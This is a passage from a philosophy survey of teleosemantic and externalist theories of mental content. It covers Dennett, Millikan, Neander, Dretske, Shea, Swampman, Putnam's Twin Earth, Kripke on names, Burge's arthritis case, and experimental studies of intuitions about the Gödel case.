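Fodor and Ernie Lepore doubt that selection has anything to do with purposes. They made up a story about Father Erosion and asked why a story about Mother Nature should be any better at showing that functions depend on interpretation. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) replies that Mother Nature was never meant as an argument. When biologists say what something is for, they answer a "why" question with a reason that no one has. If we reject all such reasons, we can't even say that an eagle's wings are for flying.

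That is a fair description of biology, but it doesn't explain how selection differs from erosion. A good explanation is that eagles have wings today partly because wings enabled their ancestors to fly. Valleys don't have offspring, so no valley has its shape because that shape helped earlier valleys reproduce. Wings can therefore have a function in a sense that valleys don't, and we can say so without mentioning minds.

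Dennett thinks we need more than this. Some enzymes correct errors when cells build proteins. An enzyme can't recognise them as errors, but correcting them was worthwhile because they were errors. Dennett infers that statements about what selection favours are intensional, like reports of beliefs. But sentences can be intensional without being about anything mental, as we saw with hearts and kidneys. The enzyme example shows that it matters which property explains a trait's success, but not that natural selection has something like a mind.

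Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation, since she simply does what she "desires" to do. Dennett defends comparing selection to an engineer by pointing out that some engineers are dull too, and adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them. He thinks selection differs from them only in degree. But even a dull engineer can want a bridge that doesn't exist yet, whereas Dennett accepts that selection can only filter the variants that turn up. Von Bülow's view seems better here, and it is compatible with the idea that our thoughts owe their content to evolution, since that idea requires selection to give things functions but not to have beliefs.

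### Content and the intentional stance

A different worry is that Dennett makes content depend on the interpreter. If an animal has beliefs only because we find it useful to treat it as if it did, perhaps it doesn't really have any. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett complains that much of what Dennett writes sounds as if we could apply the stance to anything we liked, even a thermostat. Bennett thinks we need a better justification. An animal might dig, climb a tree or wait by a hole. These actions have little in common chemically, but in each case the animal may be doing what it thinks will get it food. Explaining behavior by beliefs and desires is justified because it brings out patterns like this.

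Dennett replies that his constraints are tighter than they look. We have to assume that the animal is more or less rational, and we mustn't credit it with more sophisticated thoughts than we need to explain its behaviour. He also denies that beliefs are merely useful fictions. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, he regrets having once let people call him an instrumentalist, and again compares beliefs to centres of gravity. You won't find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but it affects whether the chair falls over. Patterns are also objective in his view. Any sequence that isn't mathematically random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if no actual observer ever does.

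Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, asks why we expect these patterns to continue. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it look like the streets in one part of Stockholm. You would be foolish to expect the rest of the sheet to look like the rest of Stockholm unless you thought someone had drawn a map. Likewise, seeing an animal act sensibly a few times gives you no reason to expect more sensible actions unless you think something designed it to act that way. The design could come from natural selection, or from something that natural selection designed.

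The intentional stance works because of facts about the animal's history that don't depend on us. Dennett agrees that ideas about evolution or learning can justify our confidence in it. This is a good answer to the charge that content exists only in the observer's interpretation, but it doesn't solve the second problem. Although the tribe's use of "glug" is a real pattern, both interpretations of the word fit it.

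### Unwilled but determinate

Dennett claims that we don't control what our thoughts are about, and that there is sometimes no fact about what they are about. Neither claim implies the other. You didn't choose your blood group, but there is a fact about which one you have. Control doesn't guarantee precise content either. A basketball coach might decide that "tall" in her notes will mean tall for a player, and there could still be players whom it is neither right nor wrong to call tall.

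Dennett remarks that Dretske and Tyler Burge have already given up the idea that thinkers have special authority over their thoughts. They resist only indeterminacy. Millikan, who thinks that evolution and learning fix content, also holds that most of our thoughts have fairly definite contents. She accuses Dennett of wavering about how far indeterminacy goes, since he sometimes writes that there *may* be no deeper facts about what people believe and sometimes that there *are* none.

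Dennett accepts indeterminacy partly because, when we try to read Mother Nature's mind, there is no text to interpret. But there was a definite number of dinosaurs, even though nobody wrote it down. Millikan warns against confusing poor evidence about the history of selection with a history that is itself indefinite. If pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and the sound of their hearts did not, that was true before anyone investigated it.

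Another reason comes from W. V. Quine, who argued that we could translate a person's words in different ways that all fit everything she says, because we can make up for a change in how we translate one word with changes elsewhere. This indeterminacy is holistic, meaning that it affects the whole language at once. Millikan replies that this argument assumes that each concept's meaning depends on its inferential links to others. Natural selection makes no inferences, so we can't reinterpret its "beliefs" and "desires" together in the same way.

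Dennett has a possible answer. He notes that some biologists object to assigning functions to separate organs, because the whole animal survives or dies together. If we assigned a different function to one organ, we could perhaps adjust the others so that our account still predicted the same overall fitness. Millikan could accept this and still deny that the accounts are equally correct, because two accounts can predict the same number of offspring while only one is right about how each organ helped.

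Millikan does accept some indeterminacy. The peacock's tail is thought to be an awkward compromise between flying and attracting mates. A state in an animal's visual system could be a similar compromise if selection favoured it for carrying two slightly different kinds of information, each needed for a different purpose. It might then have no single content. Unusual conditions can also make an ordinary perception equivocal. If you look through a stereoscope, you seem to see one picture, but there is one in front of each eye, and nothing makes your experience about the left one rather than the right. Millikan thinks the indeterminacy in these cases is local, so your belief that you are holding a stereoscope is as definite as ever.

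## How selection and learning could fix content

Natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood, but a heart isn't about blood. If selection is to explain what our thoughts are about, we need to know which functions come with content, and how a function determines what the content is. Philosophers call theories that try to explain this teleosemantic. Most of them build on one of these ideas:

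- A state represents that P if its function is to carry the information that P.
- A state represents that P if the mechanism that uses it does its job in the normal way only when P.

Roughly, a state carries information about something if that thing causes it or reliably goes along with it. A fuel gauge carries information about the petrol in the tank. If the needle sticks at "full" as the tank empties, the gauge no longer carries this information, but it is still supposed to, so it is wrong. A driver who relies on the gauge will get home in the normal way only if there is petrol in the tank. Content could therefore depend on the information a state is supposed to carry, or on what must be true for its user to succeed in the normal way. Both ideas allow for misrepresentation, because things can fail to do what they are for.

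### Etiological function

The fuel gauge has its function because engineers wanted to show drivers how much petrol they have. If the functions of our mental states depended on intentions like this, we would be explaining content by assuming it. Most teleosemanticists therefore appeal to etiological functions, which depend on a thing's causal history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes an influential definition by Karen Neander. In slightly simpler terms, an item in an organism has the function of doing F if:

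1. items of the same type did F in the organism's ancestors;
2. doing F contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives;
3. natural selection favoured the genotype that produces the item because of this.

On this definition, Joe's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too damaged to secrete any. A function also needn't be performed often, since sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although hardly any of them do. Functions can be lost too. Penguins' ancestors flew with their forelimbs, but a penguin's flippers aren't for flying, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection.

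When teleosemanticists say that Joe's gland is "supposed to" secrete melatonin, they mean that it has this function, not that anyone ought to do anything. If Kripke was right that meaning plus by "+" has consequences for what you *should* answer, etiological functions may not be enough to explain it.

Neander wrote her definition for physiology, so it mentions only natural selection. Other philosophers extend it to learning and to the spread of customs, since these can also preserve something because of its effects.

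### The disjunction problem and the frog

Joan glimpses a small fox and thinks it is a cat. According to what Fodor calls the crude causal theory, her thought represents whatever causes thoughts of that type. Since small foxes sometimes cause them, her thought would be about cats-or-small-foxes, and she wouldn't be mistaken. Fodor calls this the disjunction problem, and slugs caused the same problem for the coin detector. *Covariance II* points out that the theory also has a problem with cats that never cause anyone to think of a cat.

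One proposal is that Joan's thought represents only what causes it when her mind is working properly. Like Warren's normal conditions, "working properly" must be defined without taking content for granted, and teleosemanticists hope to define it in terms of functions.

Philosophers usually test these theories against the example of a frog. When something small, dark and moving crosses the frog's field of vision, its visual system goes into a certain state and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the wild the target is often a fly, but the frog will also snap at an inedible pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. If the state represents a fly, or food, the frog is wrong about the pellet. If it represents a small, dark, moving thing, the frog is right, even though it gets nothing to eat. If the target were a speck of meat on a thread, the frog would be right if the state represents food but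 wrong if it represents a fly.

Saying that the state's function is to detect flies doesn't settle what the state represents. Fodor imagines a place where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies is then as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe the function either way.

Another difficulty arises even where the two do not coincide. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a new form of haemoglobin helps some antelopes take up more oxygen. This lets them climb higher, where they find richer pasture and become healthier. The haemoglobin spreads because of all these effects, so all of them seem to be part of its function. The frog's detector likewise spread because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because this got frogs fed. We need a reason to pick one link in this causal chain, unless we agree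 with Dennett that there is no fact about which one the frog represents.

### Millikan: what the user needs

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a representation's content depends on how it is used after it is produced. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving may save their lives if there is danger, and wastes their energy if there isn't. Diving helped their ancestors because slaps often coincided with danger, so a slap means that there is danger at that place and time. It would mean this even if most slaps were false alarms, as long as enough of them weren't.

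Millikan thinks that a representation stands between a producer and a consumer that natural selection or learning has fitted to each other. Its content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in what she calls the Normal way, which is how earlier consumers did it when it helped them to survive or spread. For example, the direction and length of a honey bee's waggle dance vary with the direction and distance of nectar, and the bees that follow the dance fly accordingly. Because one rule covers many dances, a dance can have a definite content even if no bee has performed exactly that dance before.

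In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that controls the tongue. That mechanism's job is to feed the frog, and it fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. It made no difference whether the food was a fly. On Millikan's theory, the state represents frog food, so the frog is wrong about the pellet.

The ancestors needed things besides food, such as oxygen and gravity. A defender of Millikan can set these aside, because frogs need them all the time, not just when they are in this state. Infected flies are a harder case because they did the ancestors no good, so perhaps the state represents *uninfected* food. Millikan replies that nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about infection, so the visual system can't have the function of producing states that correspond only to healthy flies.

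Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory by imagining creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state, B, that red things cause. They enjoy being in B, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf, not red. But today's kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they would rush towards a red flag planted in a crowd of them.

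Millikan accepts this consequence. She distinguishes what a state represents from the properties that cause it, and asks how a tortoise could otherwise think "chow this way", since you can't see whether something is nutritious. This is a fair question about the tortoise, but she still has to say that the kimu run towards the flag because it looks safe to them, when it is simpler to say that they like red.

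### Neander: what the producer responds to

According to Neander, a state of a visual system represents red if the system has the function of going into that state in response to red. It has this function if natural selection favoured it partly because red things caused it to go into that state. Since red things cause the kimu's state B, B represents red too.

A frog's eyes have never responded to nutritional value as such. Natural selection can't have favoured them for a sensitivity they never had, so on Neander's theory the state represents something small, dark and moving. This means the frog is right about the pellet, but it can still make mistakes. For example, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

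The fly causes the frog's state, but so do the light from the fly and the pattern it makes on the retina. Neander needs to explain why the state isn't about the light. She argues that natural selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the thing in front of the frog, and not the other way round.

Neander's theory fits psychologists' explanations of vision, which assume that an animal's visual system represents the surface features of things before it represents anything deeper. Neander offers the theory only for perception, and it can't cover every kind of content, because it requires that what we represent can cause us to represent it. Millikan points out that tomorrow, for example, has never caused anyone to think about it.

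Some philosophers think the frog represents something else, such as a fly or small, dark, moving food. None of these theories relies on the frog's intentions, if it has any. But the disagreement shows that a history of selection doesn't fix content by itself. We also need a principle for deciding which part of the history counts, and such a principle is hard to test on the frog because we have no independent way to find out what the frog represents.

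### Dretske: does the history have to be your own?

Fred Dretske thought for a time that the evolution of a creature's ancestors wasn't enough to fix the content of its mental states, and that this content is fixed by what happens to the creature while it learns.

Dretske starts from a strict notion of carrying information, which he calls indicating. A state indicates that there is a cat only if there is a cat and, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that there is one is 1. A state therefore can't indicate something false. In his 1981 account, he tried to allow for error by distinguishing the period when someone learns a concept from the period after it. While Joan is learning about cats, her parents show her cats and correct her mistakes until a certain state occurs in her only when there is a cat. This training gives the state its content, so if a fox triggers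 it years later, it still represents a cat and Joan is mistaken.

Fodor objected that no moment ends the learning period, so nothing marks when Joan's mistakes stop being part of her training and start counting as errors. He also objected that the fox that fools her now would have fooled her during her lessons if she had met it then. So even then, her state was tied to cats-or-small-foxes.

The lack of a sharp boundary isn't fatal, since children and adults differ even though no exact moment ends childhood. The fox objection is more serious. Dretske can answer it only if the content depends on why learning preserved the state, rather than on everything that would have triggered it. If Joan's state came to guide her behavior because it correlated with cats, then foxes she never met did not help give it that role.

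In his later theory, which is along these lines, a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. He saw a difficulty in the case of certain ocean bacteria, which have tiny internal magnets that guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen. If you hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. They seem to have made a mistake, but only if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is no oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets are working perfectly.

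In 1986, Dretske proposed to solve this problem by requiring learning. You can tell that it is raining from the sound on the roof, the smell, or people's umbrellas, and you could learn to recognise it by indefinitely many other signs. Your state is about the rain rather than the signs, because there is no fixed list of signs for it to be about. On this view, an inborn detector like the frog's, which cannot learn new signs, would have no determinate content. Philosophers still disagree about whether learning solves the problem, and Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that it fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

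Dennett objected that evolution could fix content just as well as learning. One chick might learn to crouch when it sees a hawk, while another hatches already disposed to crouch. In both cases the detector controls crouching because of what such detectors indicated in the past. Learning took a few days and evolution took many generations, but it is hard to see why this difference should decide whether the chick's state is about anything. Dretske's learning requirement would also rule out misperception by any sensory system that works without learning.

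By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped the view that all content requires learning, but he still thought learning was necessary for content that explains what an individual does. If a chick learns to crouch, it crouches partly because its own state has indicated hawks. If the crouching is inborn, the fact that such states indicated hawks explains why the chick's ancestors survived, and the chick inherited the response from them. This is a good reason to say that the learned response is more the chick's own, but not to deny that the inborn state has content.

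### Shea: several kinds of history

In natural selection, some variants survive and others disappear. *Learning and Selection* (2008) concludes that many learning processes are not selection processes. For instance, you can learn a stranger's face at a glance without trying out several ways of recognising her and keeping the best. This is a problem for anyone who holds that selection gives every learned state its function.

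Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows more than one source of functions. He is concerned with the unconscious states that help you to reach for a cup or avoid people on the pavement, and sets conscious states, beliefs and desires aside. His theory uses what he calls task functions. Leaving aside things that people have designed, an outcome is a task function of a system if:

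1. the system produces it *robustly*, meaning in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions;
2. producing it has been *stabilised* by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by helping the organism itself to survive.

These kinds of stabilisation can conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its brain acquires a new task function, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival or its offspring. Some male spiders mate even though the female will then eat them. Mating has a function because of natural selection, but it doesn't help the spider survive.

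On Shea's theory, a state represents a condition if its connection with that condition explains in the right way how the system performs its task. He describes a simple machine that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One part tracks how far the machine has gone. If that part goes wrong and the machine stops too early, we can explain the failure by saying that the machine misrepresented its position. Applied to the frog, the same approach suggests an answer like Millikan's. The outcome that evolution stabilised was getting food, and the frog succeeds because its state tends to occur when food is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Shea's account resembles Millikan's and suggests that it may share her problem with infected flies.

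Shea agrees with Dretske that an individual can acquire functions in her own lifetime, but doesn't require functions to be acquired that way. A child who learns to clap because it makes her father smile has acquired one, whatever her ancestors did. This doesn't give her control over content, because her father's smiles shaped her behaviour whether or not she intended them to.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance in a swamp and forming an exact physical replica of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so his brain has no etiological functions. According to standard teleosemantic theories, none of his states is about anything.

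Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman's thoughts aren't about anything. Neander replies that anything in nature as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so we automatically think that Swampman's eyes are for seeing and that his thoughts are about what he sees. But one can agree that his eyes aren't *for* anything and still think that he sees. He may also be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. A teleosemanticist has to deny either that Swampman has the sensation or that it represents anything.

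Millikan and Neander also compare content to water. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that wasn't H2O, but since water *is* H2O, there couldn't be any. If having content requires a certain history, Swampman's thoughts are impossible in the same way, however easily we imagine them. Some biological kinds clearly depend on history. A child who looked exactly like yours by coincidence would not be your child. The comparison with water shows that the teleosemanticist's position is coherent, but it supports that position only if we already have good reason to think that content is historical.

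David Papineau thinks teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, so he can concede that a merely possible Swampman would have thoughts. Peter Schulte objects that if content could exist without selection, we can't claim to have reduced content to selection.

Others give up the historical theory of functions. Sebastián (2017), in *Functions and mental representation*, finds the main replies unsatisfactory and prefers functions that don't depend on a trait's history. Bence Nanay suggests that, roughly, a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes can have such functions immediately. Shea objects that nearly anything would be useful in some circumstances, so traits would have far too many functions unless we used history to decide which circumstances count.

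Shea's answer is a compromise, on which Swampman would start without content in the states that guide his movements but would soon acquire some. If two swamp monkeys appeared, one reaching for the grapes it sees and the other always reaching 15 degrees to the right of them, Shea thinks nothing would at first make one right and the other wrong. Once the first monkey had eaten and learned from its success, its way of reaching would have a function. This view is easier to accept than the view that Swampman could live for fifty years without ever representing anything. Shea's theory isn't about beliefs, so it doesn't show that Swampman has none in his first minute.

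If Swampman has thoughts from the start, something about him as he is now is enough to give them content. By the regress argument, it can't be his intentions alone.

### Whose purposes?

The philosopher Javier González de Prado Salas has raised a different objection, which applies even to creatures with a normal history. When you misjudge a step and stumble, the mistake is yours, and so is the purpose you failed to achieve. Natural selection doesn't correct individuals. If a frog is bad at catching flies, selection doesn't improve its aim. The frog leaves fewer descendants, and later frogs are a little different. He concludes that if selection creates purposes, they belong to the lineage of frogs. The purposes behind thought and action belong to individuals, so natural selection seems to supply the wrong kind of purpose.

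Rama (2024) makes a related complaint in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*. Natural selection explains why a population has a certain type of trait, but we want to know what gives an individual intentionality. Human hands and brains are both products of selection, and hands aren't about anything. Teleosemanticists can agree, since none of them thinks that a history of selection is sufficient for content. They also require a state to carry information, or to stand between a producer and a consumer, and hands don't do this. Whether a brain state plays such a role depends partly on what the individual is like now.

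This leaves open whose purposes they are. One reply is that a standard can apply to an individual because of that individual's history. A banknote's history, for example, makes that particular note genuine or forged. Likewise, Joe's own gland is failing, although nothing will punish or correct it. I think this explains how one frog's state can be incorrect, but it doesn't show that the frog itself is trying to achieve anything.

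A teleosemanticist can also appeal to learning, since trial and error rewards and corrects the same animal that made the attempt. González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*, add another process that works within a single organism. They treat selection as any process that promotes some things and inhibits others because of their effects, and argue that organisms do this whenever they regulate themselves. A bacterium looking for food swims in a straight line while the nutrient concentration rises. When the concentration falls, a control mechanism makes it tumble and set off in a random direction. The mechanism keeps some movements going and interrupts others because of their effects on the concentration, so the purpose of the movements is to reach higher concentrations, and that purpose belongs to this bacterium whatever its ancestors did.

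A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl has no such purpose, because no separate mechanism controls its movements. The proposal's defenders admit that a control mechanism can't malfunction by its own standard, because it sets the standard for what it controls. It can malfunction only if another mechanism regulates it. They also offer the proposal as a theory of purposes, not of content, so anyone who used it in teleosemantics would still have to explain why the bacterium represents nutrients and doesn't merely swim towards them.

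*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) goes further and proposes basing content on how individual organisms adapt to their surroundings, instead of on the selection of populations. Even someone who bases content on natural selection may want to distinguish a person's purposes from those of her parts. Millikan denies that there is any interesting line between biological purposes and the purposes we have in mind when we act. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* replies that the mechanisms in your brain may get their purposes from evolution without that being the only reason your intentions are purposeful.

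The lineage objection is a good reason to look for at least some sources of content within an individual's life, but not to think that the individual controls them. The bacterium doesn't decide what its control mechanism will promote, and a child doesn't decide which of her attempts will succeed.

### From perception to unicorns and justice

Tyler Burge complains that teleosemantic theories imply that representations are nearly everywhere, including in plants and bacteria, where talking about representation explains nothing. Some teleosemanticists accept that bacteria have representations. Schulte instead holds that representation requires a sensory system that can track a constant feature through changing stimulation, as human vision does when a plate looks round from every angle.

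It is harder to see how these theories could account for our more sophisticated thoughts, such as those about unicorns or quarks. Food and predators affected which of our ancestors survived, but unicorns didn't, because they have never existed. Quarks did affect our ancestors, but they are in everything, so detecting them would not have helped anyone tell good food from bad.

Millikan answers that new things can get functions from the mechanisms that produce them. An octopus has mechanisms for matching its skin to its surroundings. If it is placed on a background that no octopus has ever seen, the pattern it produces has the function of matching that background. Similarly, if we evolved a mechanism for learning to recognise faces, it can give you a state whose function is to recognise your new neighbour, even though your ancestors never met her.

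This doesn't help with unicorns, since there are no unicorns to recognise. But thoughts seem to have parts that we can recombine. Papineau could use this to explain how John can want to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, a desire that neither evolution nor learning ever rewarded. If John gets his concepts of burying, phones and trees from simpler beliefs and desires, he can combine them in a new way. He could also build the thought of a unicorn from the concepts of a horse and a horn, and that thought would have content even though it has no object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet worked out this kind of solution in enough detail to be fully convincing.

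Justice is even harder to explain. It has no characteristic look or smell, and it isn't obviously a combination of simpler things that we can detect. It also isn't clear that learning rewards people for identifying justice correctly, since they might get more approval for agreeing with their friends. Rival theories have similar trouble, and according to the encyclopedia, no naturalistic theory yet makes it clear how we think about democracy, quarks or even carburettors. Few people could pick out a carburettor or a quark, and most of those who think about them learned the words from somebody else. Teleosemantics is most convincing for perception and simple signals, where we can say what a state does for the creature that has it.

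## Thoughts whose content depends on other people

Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech. All he knew about either was that it was a common tree that sheds its leaves. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and if he had called a beech an elm he would have been wrong. What he knew about elms can't explain this, because he knew the same about beeches. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam concluded that what a speaker's words mean can depend on other speakers.

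### Putnam on elms and water

Philosophers had traditionally assumed that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain state of mind, and that what a word means settles which things it applies to. Together, these assumptions imply that a word applies to the same things for any two people in the same state of mind. Putnam argues that this is false:

1. Two speakers can be exactly alike in what they feel and say to themselves, and in everything else about their states of mind, when they use a word.
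2. The word can nevertheless apply to different things for each of them.
3. So a speaker's state of mind, considered apart from her surroundings, does not settle what her words apply to.

Twin Earth, where XYZ fills the lakes instead of H2O, is meant to support the second premise. Putnam sets the story in 1750, when nobody on either planet knew any chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact counterpart on Twin Earth. If someone had brought Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would have called it water. Putnam thinks Oscar would have been mistaken, although scientists would have taken about fifty years to discover this.

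Putnam holds that "water" already applied to only one of the two liquids in 1750, rather than to both until chemists narrowed its meaning. His argument depends on how we teach such words. If you point to a glass and say "this is water", you mean that something is water if it is the same liquid as this. You also assume that the glass contains what people around you usually call water, and if it turns out to be gin, you take the definition back. Scientists have to find out what makes two samples the same liquid. So a speaker's intentions partly determine what "water" applies to, because she intends the word to apply to that liquid, whatever it turns out to be.

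The meaning of Oscar's word depends on what is in the lakes, but not on experts, since no one in 1750 could have distinguished the two liquids. Experts can, however, tell elms from beeches. Putnam imagines a Twin Earth where people have swapped the words "elm" and "beech", in reply to the objection that his ideas of the two trees must differ in some subtle way. His double there matches him molecule for molecule, but is talking about beeches when he says "elm".

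Many people wear gold rings and some people sell them, but only a few need to know how to test whether a ring is really gold, because everyone else can rely on those few. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. He compares words like "gold" to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, and complains that philosophers have treated all words like hammers, which one person can use alone. He thinks every language has some words that depend on experts, though others, such as "chair", don't.

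The content of Putnam's thoughts about elms and beeches depends on other people even if his ideas of the two trees differ. He may think of elms as the trees that experts call "elms" and of beeches as the ones they call "beeches", but which trees fit these descriptions depends on what the experts do, and Putnam's double has the same descriptions in mind.

### Kripke on Feynman and Gödel

Names seem to work in a similar way. According to the description theory, a name refers to whoever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer, perhaps with more weight on the important beliefs. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, argues against it as follows:

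1. People can refer to someone by name even if nothing they believe about him distinguishes him from everyone else.
2. If their beliefs happen to fit a different person, the name does not refer to that person instead.
3. So what a speaker believes about the bearer of a name does not, in general, settle whom it refers to.

Most people who had heard of Richard Feynman knew only that he was a physicist or something, which is true of many people, but they could still talk about him. To support the second premise, Kripke imagines that Kurt Gödel did not discover the incompleteness of arithmetic, which is the only thing many people have heard about him. Instead, a man called Schmidt did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the description theory, these people are then talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks they obviously aren't. One of his real examples is Giuseppe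 Peano, whom many people know only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but people who say "Peano" are not talking about Dedekind.

Kripke suggests that a chain of communication settles what a name refers to. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads until it reaches people who have never met him. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to him even if she can't remember or misremembers where she heard the name. Suppose you learned "Cicero" from Smith, who uses it for the Roman orator, but you think you learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. You are still talking about the orator, because the reference depends on the actual chain, not on your beliefs about it. In a later lecture in *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke says the same about words like "gold", which people can use even if they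 have hardly seen any gold.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories*, many philosophers reject this view because it requires speakers to know so little. But if we required more, we would have to say that most people who have heard of Feynman can't talk about him.

### Burge and the step from words to thoughts

One could accept all this and still deny that it applies to thoughts. Perhaps Oscar and his counterpart have the same thought about a clear, drinkable liquid, and only the meanings of their words differ. Putnam's slogan that "'meanings' just ain't in the head" is compatible with this view, since it is about meanings and leaves open whether thoughts depend on anything outside the head.

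To extend the argument, we must assume that people who understand a sentence and sincerely assert it believe what it says. Suppose Oscar looks at a glass of XYZ and says "That's water". What he says is false, so his belief is false. If his counterpart says the same words about the same glass, the counterpart's belief is true. Their beliefs are true under different conditions, so the beliefs have different contents. Similarly, someone who says that Feynman was a physicist has a belief about Feynman, and she has it because the name reached her through other people.

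But does a speaker who relies on experts understand her own words well enough for this assumption to apply? Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, takes up a case in which the speaker clearly doesn't understand a word completely. A man has had arthritis for years. He knows that it is worse in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. One day he tells his doctor that he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge's argument runs:

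1. Before the doctor corrects him, the man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. His body, experiences and behaviour could have been exactly the same in a community that used "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments as well, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community, he would not have believed that he had arthritis in his thigh, because neither he nor anyone he learned from would have had a word that meant arthritis.
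4. So what he believes depends partly on how other people use a word.

In both situations, the man picks up the word from casual conversation or reading, he feels the same pains, and the same sentences go through his mind. Burge adds that the man could have died right after speaking to the doctor, so the difference doesn't depend on the later correction. The example also works for words that need no experts, since someone could similarly misunderstand whether a wide armchair is a sofa.

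The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* uses Burge's term "anti-individualism" for the view that most mental states with content depend for their nature on things beyond the individual. This doesn't mean that thoughts are outside her. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* therefore describes as misleading Putnam's slogan that meanings aren't in the head. Oscar and his counterpart have different thoughts in their heads, and their surroundings help determine which thoughts they are. A state inside you can depend on people you have never met, just as you can become an aunt because of a birth in another country, without any change in your own body.

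Burge's opponents can deny the first premise and say that the man may have a true belief about some wider class of ailments and be wrong only about what to call them. His reaction to the doctor counts against this, because he gives up his claim and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh, rather than saying that he was using the word in his own sense. An opponent could answer that he has simply learned to talk like other people, and in some cases this is clearly right. Burge discusses someone who thinks that "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink. If he says he would like an orangutan for breakfast, we don't conclude that he wants an ape. So how other people use a word affects the thoughts you express with it only if you understand the word well enough, and there is no sharp line between the arthritis case and the orangutan case.

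McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks the argument shows far less than its proponents claim. Its proponents include internalists, who hold that some content depends only on the individual, as well as externalists. Burge's argument also doesn't rule out that the man has, besides his belief about arthritis, a further belief whose content would be the same in either community. But it does give us good reason to think that in ordinary reports of what people believe, such as "he thinks he has arthritis", we take account of the language they share with others. Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now", but some philosophers think that experience alone can fix some content.

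### Do people agree about Gödel?

These arguments rely on judgements about particular cases, mostly made by philosophers themselves. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) tested whether other people share Kripke's view of Gödel and Schmidt. Earlier psychology research had suggested that Westerners pay more attention to causes when they classify things, while East Asians pay more attention to similarities. Machery and colleagues therefore predicted that East Asians would be more likely to think that a name refers to whoever fits the description associated with it.

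Thirty-one Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, where teaching is in English, read four short stories in English. Two were versions of the Gödel case, one of them about the Chinese astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih. After the Gödel story, students had to decide whether John, who has heard nothing about Gödel except that he proved the theorem, is talking about the person who really discovered it or the person who stole the manuscript. Each answer that agreed with Kripke earned one point, so a student's total for the two stories ranged from 0 to 2.

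The Americans averaged 1.13 and the Hong Kong students 0.63, a statistically significant difference. In a pilot study with other versions of the case, 19 American students had averaged 1.42 and 32 Hong Kong students 0.65. The other two stories were based on Kripke's discussion of Jonah, who could have been a real prophet even if every biblical claim about him is false. On these, the Americans averaged 1.23 and the Hong Kong students 1.32, and the difference was not significant. This may be because the stories were long and complicated, or because people in both places were reluctant to say that a speaker was talking about nobody.

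Only a little over half of the Americans' answers in the main study agreed with Kripke. So even without a cultural difference, the results would be awkward for anyone who thinks the case is obvious.

Critics have mainly objected to the wording. Lam (2010), in *Are Cantonese-speakers really descriptivists*, tested Cantonese speakers in their own language and questioned whether they really favour descriptions. Machery, Deutsch and colleagues (2010), in *Semantic intuitions*, defended the original finding with a Chinese version of the Gödel story. The question "Who is John talking about?" is also ambiguous between John's perspective and that of the narrator, who knows about the theft. When later experimenters specified the narrator's perspective, Western participants moved towards Kripke's answer, but most East Asian participants still gave the other one.

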